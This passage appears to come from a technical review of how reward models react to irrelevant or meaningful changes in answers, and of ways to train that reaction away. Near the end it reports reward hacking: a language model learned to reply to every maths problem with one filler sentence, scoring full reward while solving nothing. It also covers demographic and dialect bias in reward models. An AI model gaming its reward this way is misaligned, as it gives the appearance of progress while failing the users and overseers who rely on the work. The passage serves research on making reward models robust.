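Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested this by removing such constants. From every score, they subtracted the average score of 12 other answers to the same prompt, which left the rankings within each prompt unchanged. They then kept the top 30% of 1,512 answers. The average helpfulness of the selected answers, which people rated from 0 to 4, fell by 0.07 to 0.33 points for all six reward models. It also fell for two recent commercial models acting as judges, by 0.10 points for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 0.22 for Claude Haiku 5.5.

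So the seemingly arbitrary offsets between prompts contained useful information about which prompts had good answers. A tester who finds that a whole group of scores has shifted can't assume the shift is an error. It is also unclear how much such shifts matter after training, because language models trained on the two selections did about equally well in a preliminary experiment.

### Swapping the order of the answers

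A judge that reads two answers together may favour whichever comes first. Swapping their order is one of the safest perturbation tests because it doesn't change the wording of either answer. The judge's output should be equivariant, meaning that if it chose A before the swap, it should choose B afterwards, because B now labels the same answer. A judge that always chooses the first position picks the same answer both times on 0% of pairs, one that chooses at random does so on 50%, and one that responds only to the content does so on 100%.

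In Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's preliminary experiment, two language models judged pairs of answers in both orders. One model chose the same answer both times on 22–27% of prompts, and the other on only 8–12%. Both rates are far below 50%, so the models were mostly choosing answers by their position. But the answers came from very similar systems and differed little in quality, so these rates apply to close comparisons. They would probably be much higher for pairs with a clear winner.

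Modrzejewski and Radzikowski averaged the judge's results over both orders of the answers, so that neither system benefits from its position. If a judge always picks the first answer, averaging produces a tie, which doesn't show which answer is better. Answer order doesn't affect reward models that score each answer separately.

### Rewording the judge's instructions

The same instructions for a language model judge can be worded in many ways. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) gave five judge models the original instructions for each task and four rewordings of them. The tasks came from 12 datasets and ranged from checking facts to rating conversations.

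They mainly report agreement as kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For example, a judge that outputs "yes" 90% of the time would agree with itself on 82% of items by chance. If it actually agreed on 91%, kappa would be 0.5.

A judge that samples its answers can change its verdict even when nothing else changes, so this test needs a baseline. Subasic and colleagues measured several:

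| Who judged | What changed | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| models, with almost no random sampling | nothing | 0.89 |
| models, with ordinary random sampling | nothing | 0.39 |
| people | the wording | 0.80 |
| models, with almost no random sampling | the wording | 0.40 |

The last figure is the average in the paper's results table, but the text gives 0.24. Both are far below the figure for people. The second row shows a risk in repeating the test with ordinary sampling, which makes a judge disagree with itself about as much as rewording does here.

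The rewordings weren't perfect. For example, one changes "understandable" to "clear and easy to comprehend", which sounds like a higher standard. Annotators who compared pairs of instructions gave them an average of 76 out of 100 for asking for the same task. But people's ratings stayed much more consistent than the models' across the same rewordings, so differences in meaning probably explain only a small part of the models' disagreement.

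Rewording the instructions could also change which system a judge ranked highest. Subasic and colleagues had a judge rank four language models under each version. For factual questions, 43.3% of rank positions changed between versions, and GPT-4o ranked anywhere from first to third. No positions changed for one set of conversations. Each ranking used 100 examples, so systems of similar quality could easily swap positions.

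Yet rewording the instructions barely changed how well the judges' verdicts matched human ratings. On three datasets, their correlation with those ratings was at most 0.02 lower with the original instructions than with the best version. Many individual verdicts changed, but the changes mostly averaged out. The wording is therefore less of a concern for someone who averages over thousands of answers than for someone who trains on each verdict.

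Subasic and colleagues also suggest that newer models have the same problem, but their evidence is weak. They compared GPT-4o's scores with GPT-5.1's on the same tasks, and the scores agreed well on factual questions but poorly on summaries. This comparison shows how much the two models differ from each other, but not how much either model's scores change when the wording changes.

### When the irrelevant attribute is social

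Some perturbation tests change who seems to be speaking. Kumar, He and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, put statements like "I am a woman." or "I am a man." in front of answers. They trained reward models on public data, including legal advice from Reddit, where readers vote for the answers they prefer.

One measure, auto-influence, puts two different statements in front of the same answer and counts how often the reward model prefers each version. An unbiased model should prefer each about half the time. A second measure, cross-influence, puts one statement in front of the better answer and another in front of the worse one, and measures how much the model's accuracy changes compared with using no statements.

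With a reward model built on Llama 2 7B and trained on the legal advice, the version with "I am a woman." beat the same answer with "I am a man." 90% of the time. "I am black." beat "I am white." 79% of the time. These percentages don't show how large the preference is, because a model that always adds a hundredth of a point for one statement would prefer it 100% of the time. Cross-influence gives a better idea of the size:

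| Better answer begins | Worse answer begins | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| "I am a man." | "I am a man." | −0.4 |
| "I am a woman." | "I am a woman." | −0.1 |
| "I am a woman." | "I am a man." | +5.8 |
| "I am a man." | "I am a woman." | −9.2 |

Adding the same statement to both answers hardly affects accuracy, so a tester who did only that would miss the bias, just as they would miss a bonus for quotation marks.

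The statements may not always be irrelevant. A person's gender doesn't make their account of tenancy law more accurate, but it could matter in an answer about their own experience. Kumar and colleagues say that this kind of bias is "not inherently problematic", but add that people could exploit it. The statements are also unnatural, since few people begin legal advice this way. The model preferred answers with either gender statement to the same answers without one, so it may partly be responding to personal disclosure.

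Kumar and colleagues found strong preferences in all seven of the model architectures they tested, and suspect that the training data caused them. If so, newer models trained on similar data could have the same bias. But the seven include older models such as GPT-J, Falcon and the first two generations of Llama, so the results don't establish the size or direction of a current model's bias. The study also didn't train a language model on the biased scores.

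Dialect is a more natural test, because many people write in different dialects. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models on matched texts in African American Language and White Mainstream English, using both machine translations and texts written by people. The models' accuracy at matching human preferences was 4% lower on average for the African American Language texts, and they often scored those texts lower than the matching White Mainstream English ones. They also steered conversations towards White Mainstream English even when the prompt was in African American Language, so a chatbot trained with them could keep answering users in a dialect they didn't write in.

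More recent results are less uniform. Yang found that reward models gave higher scores to isolated words found only in African American English than to words found only in standard American English. But the models penalised dialect in complete reasoning problems, by an amount that varied with the task and the model. Testing only single words would have got the direction of the bias wrong for some of these models, and testing only one task could easily have missed the problem.

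## Training a reward model to stop reacting to irrelevant changes

Once a test shows that a reward model reacts to typos, formatting or dialect, engineers can try to train the reaction away. They can penalise it directly, add examples that teach the model what matters, give misleading examples less weight, or restrict which features the reward can use. Each method requires a way to decide which changes are irrelevant, and several reduce accuracy elsewhere.

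### Penalising a change in score

Wu and colleagues trained a reward model on answers that people had rated, so it learned to predict ratings instead of choices between answers. For each answer y to a prompt x, a language model wrote a paraphrase ỹ. If s is the human rating and r is the model's score, training reduces the average of

(r(x, y) − s)² + α (r(x, y) − r(x, ỹ))²

The left-hand term penalises wrong scores. The right-hand term penalises any gap between the scores of the answer and its paraphrase, and α, the strength of this penalty, is 10.

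A simpler remedy is data augmentation, which adds each paraphrase to the training data with the original's rating:

(r(x, y) − s)² + (r(x, ỹ) − s)²

The two formulas differ in which mistakes they tolerate. Suppose people rated an answer 3:

| Score of the answer | Score of the paraphrase | Loss with augmentation | Loss with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 10 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Augmentation favours a model that gets one of the two scores right over one that makes the same mistake twice, but the penalty for gaps between the scores favours the consistent model. A model that gave every answer the same score would avoid this penalty, and only the need to fit the ratings discourages this.

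The table shows how accurately the trained models ranked pairs of answers, before and after the changes in *reWordBench*.

| Accuracy (%) | Ordinary training | Augmentation | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| chat, untouched | 93.6 | 93.0 | 90.5 |
| chat, changed | 78.3 | 80.8 | 82.6 |
| safety, untouched | 84.6 | 79.8 | 78.9 |
| safety, changed | 75.3 | 72.6 | 73.1 |

For chat, the penalty roughly halved the drop in accuracy between untouched and changed answers, from 15.3 points to 7.9. Of this 7.4-point reduction, 4.3 points came from ranking changed answers better and 3.1 from ranking untouched answers worse. For safety, accuracy fell on both changed and untouched items. The drop still shrank from 9.2 points to 5.8 because accuracy fell more on the untouched items, so measuring only the drop would make the penalty look successful.

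Wu and colleagues suggest that performance on safety items fell because the training data contained no safety examples. But accuracy on changed code and mathematics items rose from 65.9% to 69.1%, although the data contained no examples of those either.

The penalty also helped with changes that weren't in the training data. On a harder set of chat questions, it cut the average drop caused by changes other than paraphrasing from 17.1 points to 8.9. Oddly, it cut the drop caused by paraphrasing only from 6.6 points to 6.4.

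The less sensitive, penalised reward model was also more useful for choosing answers. Wu and colleagues had each reward model pick the best of 64 answers, or trained a language model on the answers it picked. A language model judge preferred the penalised model's results in up to 59% of comparisons, and in 52–58% when the two answers had almost the same length.

Wu and colleagues mainly test rankings, but their penalty applies to scores, so it can also reduce a bonus that both answers share, such as the one for quotation marks. But it also discourages small deductions that may be justified, for example when a paraphrase is clumsy. A penalty only on changes in ranking would allow those deductions but leave the shared bonus in place.

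### Teaching what should matter as well

The penalty for gaps only trains a reward model to ignore differences. Crome, a method developed by Srivastava and colleagues, also adds examples of differences that should affect the score. A language model lists the attributes that make an answer to a question good, such as factual accuracy, then rewrites an answer to improve or worsen one of them while changing as little else as possible. The reward model learns to prefer the better version.

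To teach the model what to ignore, Crome takes two answers and pairs them with an unrelated question. Suppose one answer about boiling eggs is long and neatly formatted and another is short and plain. If the question is about train times, neither helps, so the training data record a tie. If Δ is the difference between the two scores, the loss for a tie is

−½ [log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)]

where σ(Δ) is the Bradley–Terry probability for a lead of Δ points. The loss is lowest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal, and rises to 1.55 when they differ by three points.

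Nobody has to list the irrelevant attributes, because the training can use any differences between the two answers. But a designer would not always want the answers to tie. If one answer explains how to poison someone, it should arguably score lower whatever the question was.

In practice, Crome improved accuracy on safety more than on anything else. With Gemma-2-9B as the base model and Bradley–Terry training, the results on the untouched benchmark were:

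| Accuracy (%) | Ordinary training | RRM, an earlier augmentation method | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| chat | 97.3 | 97.2 | 96.3 |
| hard chat | 58.9 | 69.2 | 65.8 |
| safety | 69.3 | 73.1 | 84.1 |
| reasoning | 91.2 | 94.4 | 95.7 |

So a model can become less sensitive to irrelevant changes without losing accuracy on untouched safety items. The training data differed from Wu and colleagues', so the two studies don't directly compare the methods. A version of Crome that reads both answers together also did better than competing methods on 21 of 23 changes from *reWordBench*.

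Srivastava and colleagues tried other ways to create ties, including pairing an answer with its paraphrase. They also rewrote the worse of two answers to match the better one's content while keeping its own style. Every version with ties did better than training without them. Ties using unrelated questions gave the best results on the untouched benchmark, while ties with matched content worked best on changed inputs. A paraphrase can accidentally change an answer's quality, and treating the pair as a tie then teaches the model to ignore that change too.

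They also used Crome to choose the best of several answers. With four candidates, a judge preferred Crome's choice in 28% of cases and an ordinary reward model's in 14%. With 32 candidates, these figures were 45% and 22%. The lead grew because there were fewer ties, but Crome still won about 67% of the cases that weren't ties.

### Giving misleading examples less weight

Edited answers can also show which human comparisons are teaching the model a bad habit. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, use them only for this purpose. A program edits the preferred answer in each comparison, for instance by removing headings or repeated sentences. If m is the preferred answer's lead over the rejected one, and mₖ is its lead after edit k, the sensitivity of that comparison is

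s = average of |m − mₖ| + μ × (share of edits that reverse the ranking)

where μ sets the extra penalty for reversals. The comparison then counts in training with weight

w = max(0.1, 1 − s)

Suppose a lead of 2 points falls to 1.8 after one edit and 1.6 after another. The average shift is 0.3, so the comparison keeps a weight of 0.7. If the lead instead falls to 1 and 0.6, the average shift is 1.2 and the weight drops to its minimum of 0.1.

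The formula measures shifts in points, so it treats a fall from 8 points to 7 like a fall from 1 to 0. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the first fall lowers the model's confidence from 99.97% to 99.91%, while the second lowers it from 73% to 50%. The first formula may therefore discount some comparisons that the model would rank correctly even without the formatting.

Even so, accuracy on the hard part of the RM-Bench benchmark, where superficial features are a poor guide to quality, rose from 41.3% to 50.0% for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 49.8% to 54.4% for an 8-billion-parameter one. These gains are substantial, but the smaller model only went from worse than guessing to as good as guessing. Its accuracy on the easy part hardly changed.

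The weights have to be updated as the model changes. When Liu and colleagues computed them only once, before training, accuracy on the hard part fell to 38.5%, below the accuracy of ordinary training, because the model hadn't yet developed the tendencies that the weights were meant to correct. Recomputing them throughout training increased computation by 12–13%.

They also tried adding the edited answers as extra training examples, each labelled as better than the rejected answer. This lowered the average over three benchmarks from 74.9 to 74.4 or 73.8, depending on the weight given to the extra examples. This result doesn't contradict those for Crome or the paraphrase penalty, because these labels don't train the model to score the edited answer and the original equally.

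### Separating features inside the model

A stricter approach is to compute the reward without using some features at all. A robot's designer can delete the numbers for a laptop's position, but a language model has no single number for flattery or length. In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) therefore train a network called CausalRM to convert the internal representation of an answer into 128 "causal" numbers and 512 "non-causal" ones. CausalRM computes the reward from the causal numbers alone.

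A second predictor, the adversary, tries to work out people's preferences from the non-causal numbers, while the rest of the network learns to make it fail. The full loss is

L_pref + 0.001 K_c + 0.001 K_n + 0.001 L_rec − 0.05 L_adv

L_pref is the usual loss for predicting preferences. K_c and K_n limit how much information the causal and non-causal parts hold. L_rec measures how badly the two parts together reconstruct the original representation, so the network can't simply discard information. L_adv is the adversary's loss, and it is subtracted so that the rest of the network is trained to increase it.

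To test the method, the researchers planted a misleading feature. They put "Sure, here is the response:" in front of 80% of the preferred answers in the training data and 20% of the rejected ones. In the test data, they added the phrase to both kinds of answer equally often. Compared with training on clean data, the ordinary reward model lost 11.4 percentage points of accuracy, while CausalRM lost 1.7.

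CausalRM also reacted less to length. The researchers grouped the preferred solutions to mathematics problems by length and calculated each group's average score. The standard deviation of these averages was 0.03 for CausalRM, compared with 0.12 and 0.09 for two methods designed for known biases, even though the researchers had specified length as irrelevant for both.

But it isn't clear why the method separates causal features from merely correlated ones. In the planted test, the phrase helped predict which answer people preferred, and nothing in the preference data marked it as irrelevant. An adversary could use the phrase, so its loss should push the phrase out of the non-causal part. The need to reconstruct the representation should then push the phrase into the causal part, which is the opposite of what the researchers want.

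The limits on information may explain some of the success. Without either limit, accuracy on the planted test fell from 70.6% to 46.0%. Removing the adversary lowered accuracy to 67.3%, so the adversary also helps, though it isn't clear from the objective how it would single out irrelevant features.

Limiting the information a reward model uses can also make results worse. When Yang and colleagues trained language models on mathematics, the models answered 74.0% of problems correctly with CausalRM, 67.8% with an ordinary reward model, and only 48.0% with an older method that compresses the representation without dividing it. The language model trained with the older method often stopped before giving a final answer in the required format, so its reward seems to have left out something that mattered.

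### Rewarding agreement

Some reward models write a critique of two answers before choosing one. Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ConsistRM*, train such a model on its own verdicts. It judges each pair eight times, with −1 for choosing answer A and +1 for choosing B. The training label is the sign of

average of the current votes + average of the past labels for this pair

If five of the eight votes favour A, the current average is −0.25. If the past labels average +0.5, the sum is +0.25, so the label is B. Each attempt earns a reward of 1 for agreeing with the label and −1 for disagreeing. Attempts that agree can earn another 0.1 if their critique is among the most similar to the others.

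ConsistRM gave four base models average accuracies 1.0 to 1.6 points higher than similar training with human labels did. Averaged over two benchmarks, the 4-billion-parameter model picked the right answer in both answer orders 59.9% of the time before training, 61.3% after training with human labels, and 65.2% after training with ConsistRM.

Liang and colleagues used human labels to remove the pairs that the model already judged correctly all eight times, so the method isn't entirely label-free. It can also reinforce a mistake the model makes consistently. A model that always picks the longer answer, or always picks whichever answer comes first, agrees with itself perfectly and so earns the full reward. Because always picking the first answer is rewarded too, the improvement on swapped answers doesn't follow from the method's design.

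### The same answer for different people

A more recent study changes how training uses the reward model's scores and leaves the reward model alone. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, built 2,582 pairs of prompts that differ only in whether a person is black or white, or female or male. Each pair has one of three labels:

| Label | Pairs | Example |
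|---|---|---|
| invariant: both prompts should get the same advice | 1,737 | cooking instructions for a black or white user |
| dependent: a correct answer must differ | 379 | notable female or male filmmakers |
| agnostic: either approach is reasonable | 466 | advice before a blind date |

They took answers that didn't mention race or gender and scored each one under both prompts of an invariant pair. The same answer scored higher under the white prompt in 69.0% of comparisons, and higher under the male prompt in 73.8%. The size of the difference depended on which prompt the answer came from:

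| Answer written for | Average advantage of the white or male prompt |
|---|---|
| white prompt | 0.331 |
| black prompt | 0.153 |
| male prompt | 0.379 |
| female prompt | 0.088 |

Demir and colleagues divide this into two effects, a constant shift in favour of one prompt and a bonus that an answer gets under the prompt it was written for. For gender, the shift favours the male prompt and is about 0.23, the average of 0.379 and 0.088. The bonus is about 0.15, half the difference between those two numbers. For race, the shift is about 0.24 and the bonus about 0.09.

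The constant shift has no effect on GRPO, the training method used here. GRPO samples a group of answers to one prompt (16 in this case), subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score, and divides by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes answers that scored above average more likely. If every answer to the male prompt gains 0.23 points, the average also rises by 0.23, so subtracting it removes the shift.

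The own-prompt bonus doesn't cancel, because it changes how answers to the same prompt compare with each other. Switching from the male prompt to the female one raises the score of answers written for women, relative to those written for men, by 0.379 − 0.088 ≈ 0.29 points. Training therefore makes each kind of answer more common under the matching prompt, even when the man and the woman need the same advice.

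### Four ways to connect the two prompts

Ordinary GRPO never compares the answers to one prompt with the answers to the other. Demir and colleagues tried four objectives that do. Let x and x′ be the two prompts, y and y′ their answers, and τ a program that swaps words such as "she" and "he" but leaves phrases like "Black Friday" unchanged.

*Response matching* penalises differences in next-word probabilities between the two prompts. This is stricter than necessary, since it also penalises harmless differences in names and pronouns.

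*Reward symmetrization* scores each answer under both prompts and uses the average:

½ [r(x, y) + r(x′, τ(y))]

An answer that scores well only under its own prompt loses some credit, but the formula doesn't penalise the gap between its two scores. An answer that scores 10 under its own prompt and 2 under the other averages 6, so it beats one that scores 5 under both.

*Reward expectation matching* penalises the difference between the average scores of the two sets of answers:

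½ (μ − μ′)²

where μ is the average of r(x, y) and μ′ the average of r(x′, y′). The constant shift now causes trouble. If the model gave exactly the same answers to both prompts, the male prompt's average would still be about 0.23 points higher, and training would change the answers to remove a difference they hadn't caused.

*Transformed reward expectation matching* avoids this by scoring both sets of answers under the same prompt:

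½ (E[r(x, y)] − E[r(x, τ(y′))])² + ½ (E[r(x′, y′)] − E[r(x′, τ(y))])²

where E means the average over sampled answers. Any constant that the reward model adds for a prompt appears on both sides of a subtraction and cancels. The objective still compares only averages, so two sets of answers with different advice would pass if they scored equally well.

### Slower growth, but still growth

Demir and colleagues started from a small model they had fine-tuned on 10,000 prompts that had no human subject. The model treated groups alike but wasn't very helpful. Ordinary GRPO made it more helpful but also more biased. Of the five training methods, GRPO produced the largest gap between groups in yes/no decisions and the lowest accuracy on questions that call for equal treatment.

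They also had three language models grade open-ended answers on whether the substance, tone and assumptions about the person's abilities would stay the same for the other group, and whether the answer made needless comments about race or gender. Ordinary GRPO got the lowest grades on all four criteria, and transformed matching did best overall.

Response matching did well on the forced-choice tests but much worse in open-ended answers. When asked about the role of a "male" or "female" change management executive, the model trained this way listed general duties for the man, while its answer for the woman added duties as a champion of gender inclusion and included the claim that women have stronger empathy. Symmetrization reduced stereotypes but sometimes added whole paragraphs about race or gender, perhaps because such paragraphs scored well under both prompts.

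All four objectives slowed the growth of bias, but none prevented it. At the start of training, answers written for a group scored almost the same under that group's prompt as the other group's answers did after the word swap. By the end, even with transformed matching, the answers written for the group scored 0.41 to 0.97 points higher.

The grades are somewhat uncertain. Each judge saw only one of the two answers and had to imagine how it would assess the same answer for the other group. All three judges gave the same grade to 81% of the starting model's answers to invariant prompts. But most grades were near the top of the scale, and the average kappa between judges, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.26.

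Because the reward model itself didn't change, it still reacts to race and gender. Anyone who used it to pick the best of many answers would have to deal with the same bias again.

### How strong to make the penalty

A stronger penalty usually reduces the reaction it targets, so the size of that reaction is a poor guide to how strong the penalty should be. Wu and colleagues found that increasing the penalty strength α kept making their model more robust to distracting text placed before the prompt. Demir and colleagues tried strengths of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 for transformed matching. A strength of 0.2 gave the smallest gap in yes/no decisions, but it also lowered the reward, the accuracy on equal-treatment questions and the judges' grades. They chose 0.1, which got the best grades and kept the reward close to that of ordinary training.

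Similarly, moderate reweighting worked best in DynaCF. Its minimum weight of 0.1 did better than larger minimums, so it helps to discount suspicious comparisons heavily while still learning a little from them.

### Who decides what is irrelevant

Wu and colleagues let a language model decide which changes were irrelevant, telling it to keep the meaning of each answer completely the same. Crome uses a language model to list the attributes that make an answer good. It still did better on average than the rival methods when a weaker model made the list, but this doesn't show that the two models listed the same attributes.

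DynaCF relies on hand-written rules. For code, one rule shortens the explanation around the program, and another removes unsupported claims about how fast the program runs. An expert may not need the explanation, but a beginner who asked for help probably does. If the reward model correctly rewards the explanation, shortening it shifts the score, and the comparison gets less weight.

Another language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, labeled the prompt pairs under a policy that Demir and colleagues had developed with domain experts. Positively framed requests count as invariant by default, and the model has to cite the specific content that should differ before it can label a pair "dependent". This puts the burden of proof on anyone who thinks race or gender matters. The researchers call these labels contestable and plan to release the pairs without their grading rubrics to avoid presenting their judgments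 as the truth.

Even correct labels don't guarantee that the model will still respond to the differences that matter. In another experiment, Demir and colleagues trained a model on invariant and dependent pairs together and applied transformed matching only to the invariant ones. The quality of its open-ended answers to dependent prompts held up better than with ordinary GRPO, but it was less accurate on multiple-choice questions where the right answer depends on race or gender.

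## Checking that the goal does not ignore something that matters

A reward model that gave every answer the same score would be useless, but it would pass any test that only makes irrelevant changes, such as adding a typo, paraphrasing or switching dialect. Such tests can only reveal excess sensitivity. To find excess invariance, a tester has to change something that matters and check that the score changes.

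Researchers found this problem earlier in image classifiers. In 2018, Jörn-Henrik Jacobsen and colleagues used a network whose internal activity they could convert back into an image. They combined the part of the activity that determined the output for one image with the rest of the activity from another. The resulting image looked like the second one to people, but the network gave the same output as for the first. The digit classifiers that gave the same answer when a 3 became a 5 had a similar fault.

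### What an omission costs

An omission from a goal becomes harmful when a system optimises that goal, because the system can give up whatever the goal leaves out. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this with a person and a robot. The person wants more of every attribute of the world, but the robot's goal depends on only some of them. Resources are limited, so past some point the robot can raise one attribute only by lowering another. The robot pursues its goal as far as it can.

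"Consequences of Misaligned AI" proves that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the goal ends at its lowest possible value. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it further and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the goal.

How bad it is for a goal to ignore something that matters depends on what the person values. Suppose there are 100 units to split between two goods, x and y. The true value is ln x + ln y, but the goal counts only x.

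| x | y | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 7.4 |
| 50 | 50 | 7.8 |
| 90 | 10 | 6.8 |
| 99 | 1 | 4.6 |
| 99.99 | 0.01 | about 0 |
| 99.9999 | 0.0001 | −4.6 |

If the split starts at 20 and 80, the robot raises the true value at first, so the goal would appear to work in an early check. Past the even split, the true value falls, and it falls without limit as y approaches zero.

Other true values give very different results. If the true value were x + y, ignoring y would lose no value. If it were √x + √y, the worst outcome would have a value of 10, compared with 14.1 for an even split.

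The paper's main theorem gives conditions under which the loss is unlimited. For every level of true value u, the set of states that are both possible and at least as good as u must be closed and bounded. This roughly means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than u. Under this condition, optimising any incomplete goal eventually brings the true value down to u or below, provided that an attribute missing from the goal can fall far enough. Without the condition, this does not happen for some incomplete goals. Diminishing returns, together with some technical assumptions, are enough to satisfy it.

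With x + y, the robot could trade one good for the other forever at no loss, so the condition fails. With square roots, y can't fall below zero, which limits the damage. The logarithms illustrate the theorem but don't strictly fit it, because the theorem assumes a true value defined for all numbers, including negative ones.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also study two remedies. One is to make the robot keep constant every attribute missing from its goal, so that any gain on the goal is a real gain. But someone has to know what to keep constant, and the list may be long. In the example, this remedy would also prevent the robot from doing anything, because all 100 units are in use.

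The other remedy is to keep updating the goal. At each check, the person asks for the attributes that currently add the most value per unit of resources. When x is 20 and y is 80, an extra unit of x adds about four times as much value as an extra unit of y, so the person asks for more x and stops when x is near 50. This works if the robot doesn't waste resources and doesn't change the world faster than the person can react. If the robot might waste resources, the only way to guarantee no loss is to switch it off immediately.

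### How much a goal has to contain

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much information about people's preferences a fixed goal needs before a very capable agent can safely optimise it. One of their theorems assumes that the designer already knows the right partition. All outcomes in a group have the same true reward, but the rewards of different groups are independent. The goal then needs at least this many bits:

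(1/p) × [v log₂(v/q) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v)/(1 − q))]

Here v is the lowest acceptable performance, and q is roughly what the agent would achieve by optimising an arbitrary goal. The agent may be unable to bring about a given group of outcomes in some environments, and p is its average chance, across environments, of bringing about the most attainable group. If p is small, the goal has to contain information about many groups, because the designer doesn't know which ones will be attainable.

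If v is 0.5, q is 0.01 and p is one in a million, the formula gives only about 2.3 million bits, or 290 kilobytes. Marklund and colleagues suggest that a safe goal could need millions or billions of terabytes, but they assume safe outcomes are so rare that specifying even one might take terabytes.

The independence assumption is also strong. Anyone who knows that a fire in a kitchen is bad can guess that a fire in an office is bad too. So the theorem is better evidence that knowing the partition isn't enough than it is for any particular number of bits.

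They also prove that, under a mild condition, even a goal with very little information can do some good if the agent optimises it gently enough. As a simple example, the robot with two goods helps if it stops early.

### Edits that change the meaning

Some reward models for mathematics score each step of a solution. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) changed solutions or questions in several ways and measured the effect on two such models' scores. Of the changes in the table, only rewording the solution preserves the meaning. The scores run from 0 to 1.

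| Change | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-7B |
|---|---|---|
| reword the solution | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| change the numbers in the question | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| insert a made-up assumption | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| replace the question with an unrelated one | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| remove the question | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Both models would do very well on a test that only reworded solutions. But one of them often kept the score high when the question no longer matched the solution. The paper is inconsistent about which one. According to its text and graphs, the Qwen model missed most mismatches and the Skywork model typically cut the score by 0.8, but the averages above show a larger fall for Qwen.

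Averages can also hide failures. When Tiwari and colleagues inserted assumptions, some solutions lost nearly all of their score under the Qwen model, while others lost almost nothing. A tester should therefore report how often a model misses a change as well as the average.

*Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern. Removing the problem barely changed the scores, but changing numbers or disrupting the reasoning changed them a lot. The paper concludes that reward models mainly assess whether a solution is coherent. This doesn't seem true of all reward models, since the six general ones that Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested gave clearly lower scores to answers paired with the wrong prompt.

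Training can exploit what a reward model ignores. Tiwari and colleagues trained a small language model on competition problems, using the Qwen model's scores as its only reward. Within 100 steps, the reward reached 1.0 and accuracy fell to 0%. The language model learned to answer every problem with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." The reward model was trained to find mistakes, and this sentence contains no mathematical mistake, so it received a high score even though it made no progress on the problem.

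A smaller Skywork model failed differently. The reward rose above 0.8, but accuracy peaked at 3–4%. Rewording the trained model's solutions to new problems cut their average reward from 0.641 to 0.472, so much of the gain came from style. Rewording ordinary solutions had barely affected the larger Skywork model. The comparison is imperfect because the models differ in size, but it suggests that a test on ordinary text can miss reactions to style that training later exploits.

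### When the user asks for a style

If someone asks for an explanation that a teenager could follow, a formal legal definition is a worse answer, even if it is more precise. Reward models can miss this difference because engineers often treat style as noise and train the models to ignore it.

*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tests whether reward models respond to such requests. Each of its 1,097 items has four answers that differ in formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure. Language models then wrote four prompts for each item, each making a different answer the best one. In an item about armed robbery, one prompt asks for a precise legal definition and another for an explanation for teenagers at a community safety workshop. Each prompt also has two paraphrases, which should produce the same ranking.

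The best of the 24 reward model configurations picked the better of two answers 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The highest score for picking the best of four answers was 49%, compared with 25% for guessing.

A reward model that always preferred formal answers would still be right about half the time, because each answer in a pair is the better one under one of two prompts. A model that is right 70% of the time judges between 40% and 70% of the pairs correctly under both prompts, so even the best model failed to adapt to the request for at least 30% of the pairs.

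A model can also be accurate without being consistent. A 235-billion-parameter language model that ranked all four answers at once had the best score for picking the top answer, but it gave the same full ranking under all three phrasings only 16% of the time. A specialised 8-billion-parameter reward model was almost as accurate and gave the same ranking 58% of the time.

Language models wrote both the prompts and the answers, so real requests might be easier or harder. Still, the results show why "ignore formality" is a poor rule for a reward model. A better rule is to ignore formality unless the prompt gives a reason to care about it.

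### When groups should be treated differently

Many fairness tests change a person's race or gender and check that the output stays the same. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and classified 32 as based on equal treatment of groups. A model that ignored group differences entirely could do well on those 32.

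One benchmark has eight sets of 2,000 multiple-choice questions. In half of the questions, the right answer distinguishes between two groups, and in the other half it doesn't. Some questions are about facts. For example, US law allows a synagogue to consider only Reform Jews when hiring an executive director. Other questions, such as who should avoid wearing a war bonnet to a costume party, depend on values.

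Their two measures use three counts. Let A be the number of times a model picks the right group when the groups should be distinguished, N the number of such questions, and W the number of times it distinguishes between groups when it shouldn't. Then

difference awareness = A / N

contextual awareness = A / (A + W)

A model that never distinguished between groups would score zero on difference awareness, while one that always did, and picked the right group whenever there was one, would score 100% on that but only 50% on contextual awareness.

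Wang and colleagues tested ten models in late 2024. Gemma-2 9B and GPT-4o scored at least 95% on two earlier fairness benchmarks, but rarely above 75% on either new measure, difference awareness or contextual awareness. More capable models scored higher on contextual awareness but not on difference awareness. Instructions to avoid bias usually reduced difference awareness, even on factual questions. One model correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation, then changed its answer when told to be fair.

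In *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) repeated the four value-based question sets with newer models. They tried a two-step prompt in which the model first decides whether group membership matters and then answers. This prompt gave the highest difference awareness in 28 of 40 combinations of model and question set. They argue that models can recognise relevant differences but tend to fall back on equal treatment because it is simpler.

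But the gain partly came from distinguishing between groups more often, including when that was wrong. The table shows GPT-5.6-Luna's results on questions about whether to increase a group's representation in an occupation. The figures for equal treatment follow from the reported overall accuracy.

| Method | Correct when groups should be treated differently | Correct when they should be treated equally |
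|---|---|---|
| direct answer | 77% | 44% |
| two steps | 90% | 14% |
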